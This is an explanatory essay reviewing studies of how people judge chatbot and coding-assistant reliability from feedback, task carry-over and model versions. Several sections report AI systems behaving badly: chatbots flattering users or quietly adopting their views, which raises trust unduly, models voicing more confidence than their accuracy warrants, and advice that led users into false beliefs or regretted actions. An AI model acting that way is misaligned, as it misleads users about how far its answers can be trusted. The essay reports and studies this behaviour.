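Participants in such an experiment believe a machine is driving, but they are responding to a careful human driver. Their answers can show how trust develops over a series of good rides, but not whether passengers would notice if the car were less reliable. An experimenter could test that by giving different groups cars that fail at different rates and asking each group to estimate how often its car fails. Researchers have already varied failure rates this way with simpler decision aids.

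## Do people learn how reliable a chatbot is by using it?

Researchers can control how often a chatbot is wrong by telling it which answers to argue for. Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments and found that people came to rely less on a chatbot that kept getting things wrong, but only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Those who never saw the correct answers were as willing to follow a chatbot that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times.

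### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it goes down). Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, usually for a minute or two. Jones and colleagues told the chatbot which answer to defend each time and allowed it to lie.

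In the first four conversations, the chatbot defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the chatbot's answer. A dash marks a combination the researchers didn't test.

| Experiment and participants | Correct answers shown? | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
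|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: 140 US adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed the chatbot even after seeing it get four questions wrong. They felt very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of people that unsure would have switched answers by chance. The conversations didn't help participants answer the fifth question, since 51% across all three groups had the right answer beforehand and 47% had it afterwards.

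The second experiment repeated the first without showing students the correct answers, and the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. Because different students took part at a different time, something other than feedback could have caused the change. So in the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and found the same pattern. Without feedback, more students followed the bad chatbot than the good one (48% against 38%), but a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.35).

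The fifth question in the third experiment was one the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Everyone who switched therefore abandoned a correct answer, including the 67% who followed a chatbot that had answered all four earlier questions correctly. Whether they reasoned badly depends on how accurate their confidence was. With a uniform prior, the chatbot's four correct answers raise its expected reliability to 5/6, or 83%. Even then, if a student really has a 95% chance of being right and the chatbot disagrees, the chatbot's answer has only a 21% chance of being correct.

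However, when participants across the experiments were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. A student who accounted for this would estimate that the chatbot had an 80% chance of being right and switch to its answer. Feedback gave students a reason to do so, because it also showed them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong.

### Learning without the answers

Nobody became suspicious of a chatbot that was wrong every time, partly because of how Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions. Each participant had answered two of them correctly and two incorrectly, all with high confidence. A chatbot that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while a chatbot that was always wrong did the reverse. Either way, the participant saw the chatbot agree twice and disagree twice.

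The researchers did this to remove a clue that people had used in earlier experiments. Outside the laboratory, people can often use it. Suppose someone's confident answers to two-choice questions are right 90% of the time. A chatbot that was always wrong would contradict 90% of those answers, and one that was always right would contradict only 10%. That person could learn a lot about a chatbot's reliability by asking about familiar subjects, even with nobody to mark the answers. The experiments therefore show that people struggle to judge a chatbot's reliability from its arguments alone, not that they can never judge it without feedback.

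The chatbot's arguments helped students somewhat in judging whether it was right. In the third experiment, when the chatbot disputed an answer a student was confident in and the correct answer wasn't revealed, it persuaded the student over 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Many students therefore resisted a false claim but relied on the same chatbot just as much in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

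This resistance also depended on participants' initial confidence. Across the combined experiments, true claims had an estimated advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones when participants began 90% confident, but only about one point when they began 50% confident. People who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer therefore have difficulty noticing when it is wrong. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as experts in a subject were not.

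Participants' later ratings were sometimes more accurate than their behaviour. In the second experiment, they said the always-right chatbot had made fewer incorrect statements (an average of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) than the other two (4.0 each), but they had followed all three equally. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most had followed it. A trust questionnaire alone would have made these users look more cautious than they were.

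### From the experiments to ordinary use

These questions were unusually hard. When 90 other students tried them, they got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that many of the wrong answers are tempting. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also used questions that most people get wrong. When a chatbot gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with 78% of its wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. The paper attributes the higher agreement with wrong answers to the choice of questions and doesn't treat it as a general finding. Likewise, a much larger share of people may have followed Jones and colleagues' chatbots than would have on everyday questions.

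The chatbots had also been told which answers to defend. A chatbot in ordinary use generally tries to answer correctly, and its mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise than a deliberate case for a false answer. Some false answers were hard to defend. One question asks when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles daily and fills it on day 10. Chatbots told to defend the wrong answer, day 5, gave it up in 54% of conversations.

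The experiments made learning easier than it usually is in another respect, because their chatbots were either always right or always wrong. Real users are more likely to be choosing between chatbots that are, say, 90% and 98% reliable, and feedback on five answers would rarely be enough to tell them apart.

The first three experiments used students at one US university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth recruited adults online but gave all its decision-makers feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from students. Nobody earned money for correct answers. Participants had just five short conversations in one sitting, while someone who has used a chatbot for a year has had many more chances to catch it contradicting itself.

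The effect of feedback does seem likely to carry over beyond the study. The same kinds of students, talking to the same model about the same questions, adjusted to a chatbot's record only when they saw the correct answers. So a pleasant first week with a chatbot is weak evidence of its reliability if the user never found out which of its answers were correct.

### High reliance from the start

Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin cautiously and rely on it more as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, of the participants the chatbot disagreed with in the first conversation, 83% adopted its answer. After four correct answers, 90% did, which isn't a significant increase. The researchers conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

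The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second, because 83% leaves little room to rise. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because the chatbot argued for the right answer in most of the first conversations but in only about half of the last ones. When the researchers compared first and last conversations in which the chatbot was equally likely to be assigned the right answer, reliance rose from 74% to 90%, though another version of the analysis gave a less clear result. A good record may therefore increase reliance a little.

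It is also unclear how much of this early reliance reflects trust in AI itself. In the third experiment, about half the students had no conversation and saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" (LLM means large language model) telling them which answer was correct. Among those who received feedback, roughly 30% followed the first message that contradicted them, compared with well over half in the first conversation. If trust in AI were the main reason students followed it, the message alone should have worked nearly as well, so the chatbot's arguments seem to have mattered more.

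Relying on a chatbot at the start can be reasonable. Participants got about half the questions right on their own, and the models could answer the questions correctly when they weren't told to argue for the wrong side. Someone who had found chatbots accurate in the past had good reason to listen to this one.

Past experience might explain why some participants kept listening after four errors. If someone starts out believing that chatbots are right 90% of the time, and gives this belief as much weight as twenty answers, their prior is Beta(18, 2). Four errors lower the mean only to 18/24, or 75%. Following the chatbot would still look sensible on a question where that person has no idea of the answer. The researchers did not measure prior beliefs, so this is only one possible explanation.

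### AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues also had people play the chatbot's role. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record made a large difference for AI advisers (90%, against 55% for those that had been right half the time) but almost none for human advisers (51% against 45%).

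The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Almost everyone who talked to the AI guessed correctly, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought it was an AI. Those who guessed wrong about the human followed the advice about as often as the others did, so this doesn't show that people trust an adviser more because it is an AI.

The human advisers also had a harder job, because they were fellow participants with no special knowledge and had to defend the answer the researchers gave them, whether or not they believed it. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". People may not give an adviser much credit for a right answer supported by a silly reason. Expert human advisers might have done much better.

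People can also prefer an AI adviser without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another participant, or received no advice, and the researchers told them truthfully which it would be. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. But the average amount they chose to give the charity didn't differ significantly. It was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice.

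A decision about donating has no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether the higher ratings were justified. The advice also gave people little reason to change their plans, since ChatGPT endorsed them in 87% of conversations. When advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged almost the same as the human advisers'. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the adviser was often trying to change the participant's mind.

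### Length, confidence and flattery

Users who can't check an answer may judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate such judgments are. They showed 301 people answers from three now-outdated models and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

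Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by how often a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 or 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, scored about 75 to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

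In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People thought answers with longer explanations were more likely to be correct, but the added length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% at this with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", too small a difference to suggest that either was better. Length may also have helped the AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, whose messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', but those messages also contained more mathematics and better reasons.

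Reading a model's explanations of its reasoning can also make people overconfident about predicting what it will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

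Confident wording raises perceived accuracy too. This would help users if models used it only when they were probably right, and Steyvers and colleagues found some support for that idea. They collected people's responses to explanations in different tones, then kept only those where the tone matched the model's internal confidence. In these responses, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

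Models don't reliably match their tone to their accuracy on their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that every model tested expressed more confidence in answers presented as its own than in the same kind of answer from the user, without a matching gain in accuracy. The increase was largest when models expressed confidence in words, which is how most users encounter it. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people became more confident after seeing a model's answers, particularly when the model also stated how confident it was.

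Agreement and praise can also make a chatbot seem more reliable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared an AI that tended to side with users with one that didn't. Participants rated the agreeable AI's responses 9% higher in quality, had more confidence in its capability and reliability, and said they were more likely to use it again. A new user could therefore conclude from a trial that a chatbot gives good advice when it mostly agreed with them.

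In Jones and colleagues' conversations, participants were more likely to accept a chatbot's answer if its opening message had flattered them, even after accounting for how they had started the conversation. The odds of acceptance were about two and a half times as high. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so a chatbot may have flattered people more when they already seemed willing to listen.

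Flattery can also make users suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), many people who talked to a chatbot that complimented them and adopted their opinions became sceptical and trusted it less. Some compared it to a "yes man". People had more trouble noticing when a chatbot adopted their views in a neutral tone, and one participant took its change of position as a sign that their own argument was strong. Neutral agreement may therefore distort beliefs about reliability more than obvious praise does.

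### What users say they have learned

People who use chatbots in everyday life often say mistakes have taught them to be careful. In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). They asked about hallucinations, which are statements that sound plausible but are false. About two thirds of the users had noticed some, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure.

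When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents reported no change, 20% a small fall and 31% a large one. Ryser and colleagues interpret the answers as a sign that users adjust their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. About half said they checked its answers selectively, 38% said they always checked, and 11% said they never did.

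These answers show that many users know chatbots make mistakes, but not whether they know how often. The 49% whose trust didn't change may have expected some errors all along, since most respondents already knew about hallucinations, or they may have ignored what they saw. Respondents' estimates of the error rate would help distinguish these explanations. Some respondents also contradicted themselves, saying they checked everything while accepting ChatGPT's summaries without question.

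One respondent said they followed their "gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange. This can catch an absurd claim, but users who check only the answers that look wrong will miss false statements that seem normal. As the earlier calculation of missed errors showed, more practice of this kind can make users more confident in an overestimate of the chatbot's reliability.

At least two respondents seem to have lost trust in AI because the survey itself included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that after seeing it, "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Like the students in the feedback groups, this person learned from being shown an error that ordinary use had not revealed. But a single example doesn't show how common errors are, so people could also lose more trust than is warranted.

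### Which mistakes come to light

Some everyday tasks expose a chatbot's mistakes almost at once. A spreadsheet rejects a formula with a missing bracket, a link to a nonexistent page fails when someone clicks on it, and wrong directions through menus soon prove wrong when someone follows them. After receiving wrong menu directions and some bad advice about passwords, one participant in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* described their trust in the chatbot as "shattered". The researchers suggest that people may be less likely to distrust advice on unfamiliar subjects.

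Even quick feedback may cover only part of an answer. A working link shows that the page exists, but the user has to read it to see whether it supports the chatbot's claim. A spreadsheet formula can run without errors but still add up the wrong column. Someone who follows a chatbot's cake recipe learns the same evening whether the cake rises, although if it doesn't, the oven may be the cause. If the chatbot also said the leftovers would keep for a week, a good cake doesn't show whether that is true.

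Reliability is harder to judge for medical advice because people often recover anyway. Suppose 90% of people with a minor complaint get better within two weeks if they receive good advice, and 80% do if they receive useless advice. If someone follows a chatbot's advice on ten such occasions and recovers every time, the evidence favours a chatbot that always gives good advice over one that always gives useless advice by only about three to one ((0.9/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 3.2). With a serious illness, a single mistake may do harm before the patient can learn anything from it.

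Legal and tax advice may go untested for years. If a chatbot tells a bookkeeper that an expense is deductible, they may find out whether that is true only if a tax inspector checks the accounts, which most likely will never happen. A badly worded contract clause causes no trouble unless the parties have a dispute. By the time a mistake is discovered, the user may have forgotten where the advice came from, or the company may have replaced the model that gave it.

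Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on career and business decisions is also hard to interpret. A rejected job application, for example, could have many causes. Historical and political questions may never get a definite answer. The researchers compared only immediate, authoritative feedback with no feedback, so we don't know how much people learn from feedback that is late or ambiguous.

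User ratings fit the idea that people react to mistakes they can see. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs up than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice received a much lower share. In a separate sample, users who had acted against their values had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it, often immediately.

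The second group's ratings are low partly because the researchers looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, when identifying it. The first group's high ratings are more informative, because those users had apparently come to believe something false and nothing in their ratings suggested they had noticed.

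## Does an impression from one task or one version carry over to others?

A trial covers a few tasks and one version of a chatbot, so users have to guess how far its results apply to other tasks and versions. A user who catches a mistake about tax, for example, has to decide what it implies about the chatbot's recipes, or about the same chatbot next spring. The chat window accepts almost any request, but the model behind it may be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. The company can also replace the model without changing the window.

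### Three tasks with one assistant

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people judge an AI's reliability across different tasks. They gave 240 US adults what looked like a single AI assistant for three kinds of task: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers so that it got 30% of the grammar tasks, 60% of the travel tasks and 90% of the picture questions right. Participants did ten tasks of each kind, in varying orders, for 7,200 tasks in all. Each time, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right.

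Participants carried part of their impression from one kind of task to the next. If they finished one task with a belief 10 points higher, they began the next with a belief about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 points higher in a simpler one. The simpler analysis adjusts less for some people being more optimistic about AI throughout, which probably explains part of the difference.

Optimism could also explain some of the remaining 3 points. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, which depended on the order each person happened to get, also predicted the next starting belief, which is better evidence that experience itself carried over. Actual accuracy no longer helped predict that belief once the analysis included participants' own beliefs, so it seems to have had an effect only through the impression it left.

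Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated, which is a strict standard. Someone who knows nothing about an assistant's travel planning can reasonably take good answers about pictures as a sign of general quality. That inference was bound to mislead in this experiment because everyone saw all three levels of accuracy. After the 90% task, the other two averaged 45%, and after the 30% task, they averaged 75%. Participants couldn't have known that, and in a real product, an assistant that is good at one task may well be good at others.

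### Half the step

Participants also changed their beliefs too slowly within each task. At the start, the researchers asked them what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. These replies show how much weight each person gives their prior, which the Beta calculation uses to determine how much their belief should change after each result. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as they should have.

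Psychologists have called this under-reaction "conservatism" since the 1960s. The 52% comes from only 3,430 updates because many people's replies to the hypothetical questions failed quality checks. Looser analyses with up to 6,560 updates gave 47 to 49%.

This finding is hard to reconcile with some researchers' finding that trust fell steeply after a single early error. Those researchers mostly measured trust ratings or acceptance of advice, which have no obvious correct step to compare with. Participants here also saw so many errors in some tasks that one more may not have surprised them.

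Carry-over and conservatism can combine. Suppose two people are about to plan trips with the assistant, which gets 60% of trips right. One has just used it for picture questions and believes it is 85% reliable. The other has just used it for grammar and believes it is 35% reliable. If 3 of every 10 points of difference carry over, their 50-point gap shrinks to 15 points on the new task, so they might start at 70% and 55%.

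Both then see the assistant get six trips out of ten right. If each gives their prior as much weight as ten answers, their estimates should move to 65% and 57.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. If they move only 52% of that distance, they reach about 67% and 56%, still 11 points apart. If 30% of that gap carries over to a third kind of task, their estimates there would differ by about 3 points.

Based on these averages, a first impression fades as someone tries more kinds of task, provided they learn which answers were right. A person who first tries an assistant on an easily checked task and then uses it for legal questions may never get the feedback that would shrink the initial 15 points.

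The more accurate participants thought the AI was, the more often they let it answer, especially in the grammar task, where it was usually wrong. Confidence in their own ability had the opposite effect.

### From Spanish to English

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had already looked for carry-over in a more realistic setting. In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025), they asked 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs to write two charity advertisements, one in English and one in Spanish. Participants could use an assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1, which followed instructions better in English than in Spanish when the researchers tested it.

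People who began with English used the assistant's drafting feature 28 times for the English advertisement. Those who had already written in Spanish used it only 10 times, or about 64% less (p = 0.04). People who began with English also used the feature more for Spanish than those who began with Spanish (p = 0.017), which suggests the opposite error.

Both results fit carry-over, but they also mean that the English-first group used the feature more in both languages. With 16 people in each group, a few keen users in that group could produce the same pattern. Readers gave the charity about as much whichever group had written the advertisement, so the lower use did no visible harm.

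Biswas and colleagues describe two other experiments with more abstract tasks. In one, by Erlei and others, a systematic error in one prediction task led people to delegate less of a second, independent task to the AI. In the other, by Pareek and others, people judged an AI's ability to classify unfamiliar things by how well it had classified familiar ones. Beginners make the same inference when they test a chatbot on subjects they know well.

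### What people infer from one answer

When people see a language model answer one question, they generalise to some other questions but not all. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected nearly 19,000 pairs of before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

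For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other, as when a correct answer about a television sitcom was paired with an arithmetic question. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that did affect people's estimates. That model predicts a 46% chance that a wrong answer will change someone's mind about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. A right answer to an easy question is weak evidence about harder ones, but people take a mistake on it as a bad sign for all of them.

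Generalizing from one task to others can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is never worse on any question. But a user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be correct. If the user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

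Vafa and colleagues also looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's predicted expectations matched each model's answers. When misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57 out of 1. When misplaced confidence counted 99 times as much, as it might for medical advice, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

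The argument about mathematics is sound, but the second result is weak evidence that the problem made GPT-4 worse for its users than a weaker model would have been. With that weighting, the score is roughly people's average doubt about a model's answers to the questions it got wrong. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions, so chance may explain some of the ranking. The score also adjusts for how often each model is wrong, so GPT-4's last place doesn't mean that its users would have accepted more wrong answers in total.

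Current models answer most of these test questions correctly, but uneven ability has persisted. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites work by Mancoridis and others on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood it would find easy. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly but do badly at recognising which texts contain one.

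### Easy for people, hard for machines

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people misjudge AI in this way because they assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI. The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to an early version of ChatGPT, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. The chatbot did no better on problems that people found easy than on those they found hard.

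Participants expected the AI to do better on easy problems than on hard ones, though they expected this more strongly of a person. They lost more confidence in the AI when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem.

In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether a human or the AI should solve a problem, and learned each time whether the one they chose had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. Yet 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box".

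Even 60 rounds of feedback did not correct this mistake, perhaps because participants saw results only for the option they had chosen. The mistake made little difference to scores here. On a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems, using the AI for everything would get about 13 right on average, and the best policy about 14. The difference would be larger if the AI were much worse at the easy tasks.

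Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents useless answers that Dewey had actually given, some related to the question and others not. In their hypothetical example, someone asks which car seat to buy. A related answer explains where in the car to install the seat, while an unrelated one recommends a brand of baby food.

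The two kinds of answer were equally useless, but parents who saw the stranger ones lost more trust in the chatbot, Dewey. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second went on to use it, so there is little evidence on lasting use. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that the parents read too much into how odd a mistake looked.

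In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman similarly found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make "blatant" mistakes, meaning ones that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. The effect was weaker when the researchers first increased participants' expertise.

### Blaming other systems

A bad experience with one AI system can also put people off others. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, ran a survey experiment with several algorithms, each helping with a different task. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The effect seems to work partly through people's beliefs about how much humans and AI can achieve together.

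A larger set of studies, reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), suggests that people generalise more from one algorithm's failure to a different algorithm than from one official's failure to a different official. Across 13 studies, 3,724 participants learned about a failure by an algorithm or a person in a government service, such as one that decides benefit claims. Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that AI systems are all much the same.

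For government systems, that belief is probably wrong, because agencies build their own or buy them from different suppliers. It is more reasonable for chatbots, since two products with different names may run on the same model. Participants in these studies read about failures instead of experiencing them, so the effect of a disappointing free trial could be larger or smaller. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) used written scenarios to test moral judgements, not beliefs about accuracy. It found that people held one AI's bad behaviour against AIs in general more than they held one person's bad behaviour against other people.

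### Old and free versions

In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that two groups of people were talking past each other about AI, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. The first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, often the year before, and judged AI by the silly mistakes they saw. The second group paid for the newest models and used them professionally for programming, mathematics and research, where progress had been fastest.

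Karpathy's explanation involves both versions and tasks. Free and older models were weaker, and companies can train models more effectively on work that a computer can check, such as code. Someone who used the newest model only to write letters might therefore still share the first group's opinion. Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest why the first group's impression would spread to other tasks. People treat a silly mistake as strong evidence of low ability because it is a failure at something they find easy.

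That same month, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) cited the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff when users asked. It ran on a model from the time of GPT-4o. Willison wrote that people might expect the AI they can talk to is the smartest one, "but it really isn't".

This example is now out of date. OpenAI "finally upgraded" the voice model in July 2026 (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the new model, GPT-Live, passes harder questions to a stronger text model, which the company promises to keep up to date. By late September, voice mode could run on any of the three GPT-6 models, Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*.

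*One model talks another one thinks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, the old voice mode scored 45.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the best version of the new one scored 84.2%. Suppose someone asked the old mode 20 questions of this difficulty and it got 9 right, then asked the new mode another 20 and it got 17 right. If they count all 40 answers equally, they will estimate the new mode's reliability at 65%. If they also update at about half the correct rate, they will only reach 55%. Someone who knew that the model had changed could ignore the first 20 answers and arrive at 85%, very close to the 84.2% in OpenAI's tests.

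Most upgrades are harder to notice. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its faster models, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine and law, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows*. If the older model made false claims in 4% of answers, the newer one would make them in about 2%. A short trial is unlikely to reveal that difference, but a user who still expected the old error rate would be too pessimistic by only about two percentage points.

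### Do free users really think less of AI?

Karpathy's claim about who believes what is harder to check than the claim about voice mode, because no public survey appears to have asked free and paying users how reliable they think AI is and compared their answers with the products they use. There are only indirect hints. In the three-task experiment, people who scored higher on AI literacy expected more of the assistant before seeing any of its answers, by about 2 points out of 100 for each point on the literacy scale. But the experiment used a single simulated assistant, and the result doesn't show whether the less literate participants had formed their views on old versions.

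The ChatGPT users who told Ryser and colleagues that their trust had fallen were describing models that are now about two years old. Some have probably used newer versions since and changed their minds, but nobody seems to have asked them again.

Even a direct comparison of free and paying users would have the same weakness as J.D. Power's comparison of robotaxi riders with other people, because people who think highly of AI or whose work suits it are more likely to pay for it. Researchers could run a better test by asking people when they last used AI, which version they used and how many tasks from a fixed list they think today's best model can do, then giving that model the same tasks. If Karpathy is right, people who last used AI long ago should underestimate the model, even when the comparison covers only people who do similar work.

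### A strong demonstration and a weaker product

People can also make the opposite mistake, judging a weaker product by a stronger one. Someone might watch a colleague's paid coding agent restructure a large program in an hour, then trust a free chatbot with a tax return. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments give a reason to expect this, because success at tasks that people find hard raised expectations most. In the three-task experiment, a good impression from one task also raised people's starting belief about the next. No study seems to have tested how people use a free product after seeing a paid one demonstrated.

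An impression of one version of voice mode could easily carry over to another. The score of 84.2% belongs to GPT-Live-1 with high reasoning, which is available to paying users. *One model talks another one thinks*, written at the July launch, reports that free users get a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, which can consult only GPT-5.5 Instant. Human raters liked the two versions almost equally, preferring GPT-Live-1 to the old voice mode 75.7% of the time and GPT-Live-1 mini to the old mode 69.2% of the time. A free user who has heard a friend's paid version answer difficult science questions might notice little difference in how natural the conversation sounds, and so expect equally good answers from the free version.

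Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to use AI mainly by talking to it. If so, more people will form their first impression from a conversation in which a fluent voice may hide a weak answer. Missing features are easier to notice than a smaller model's wrong answers, which may look just like right ones. In August 2026, for example, free users couldn't set ChatGPT to act automatically whenever an email arrived, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), and any who tried would learn about the limit immediately.

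## What do programmers learn from early use of coding tools?

Programmers can check an AI's work by running it, which most chatbot users can't do. A program with a missing bracket won't start, and one that calls a nonexistent function crashes. Many projects also have automated tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments noticed that a chatbot was bad only when someone showed them the right answers, but a programmer can often get similar feedback within seconds.

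Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes software as "unusually amenable to supervisory oversight". Programmers should therefore be among the quickest to learn how reliable their tools are. Studies of new users only partly support this. One reason is that running code exposes some faults but leaves others hidden.

### Faults that tests miss

Suppose an assistant writes a search box for a customer database, and the code pastes whatever the user types straight into a database command. Searches for ordinary names like "Smith" work, so the tests pass. But someone who types part of a database command instead of a name may be able to read or delete the whole table. A programmer who tries the assistant for an afternoon sees a working search box, and will learn about the flaw only if a reviewer, a security scanner or an attacker finds it.

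Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, describe an experiment by Perry and others in which people who used an AI assistant wrote significantly more insecure code than people who didn't, but felt more confident that their code was secure.

Maintenance problems also take time to appear. If an assistant writes the same tax rate into six different files, the program works correctly until the rate changes. Then someone who may never have used the assistant has to find all six. Other problems affect colleagues immediately. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. These figures don't prove that AI caused the extra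 bugs, but they suggest how a developer could have a good month with a new tool while the team's problems increased.

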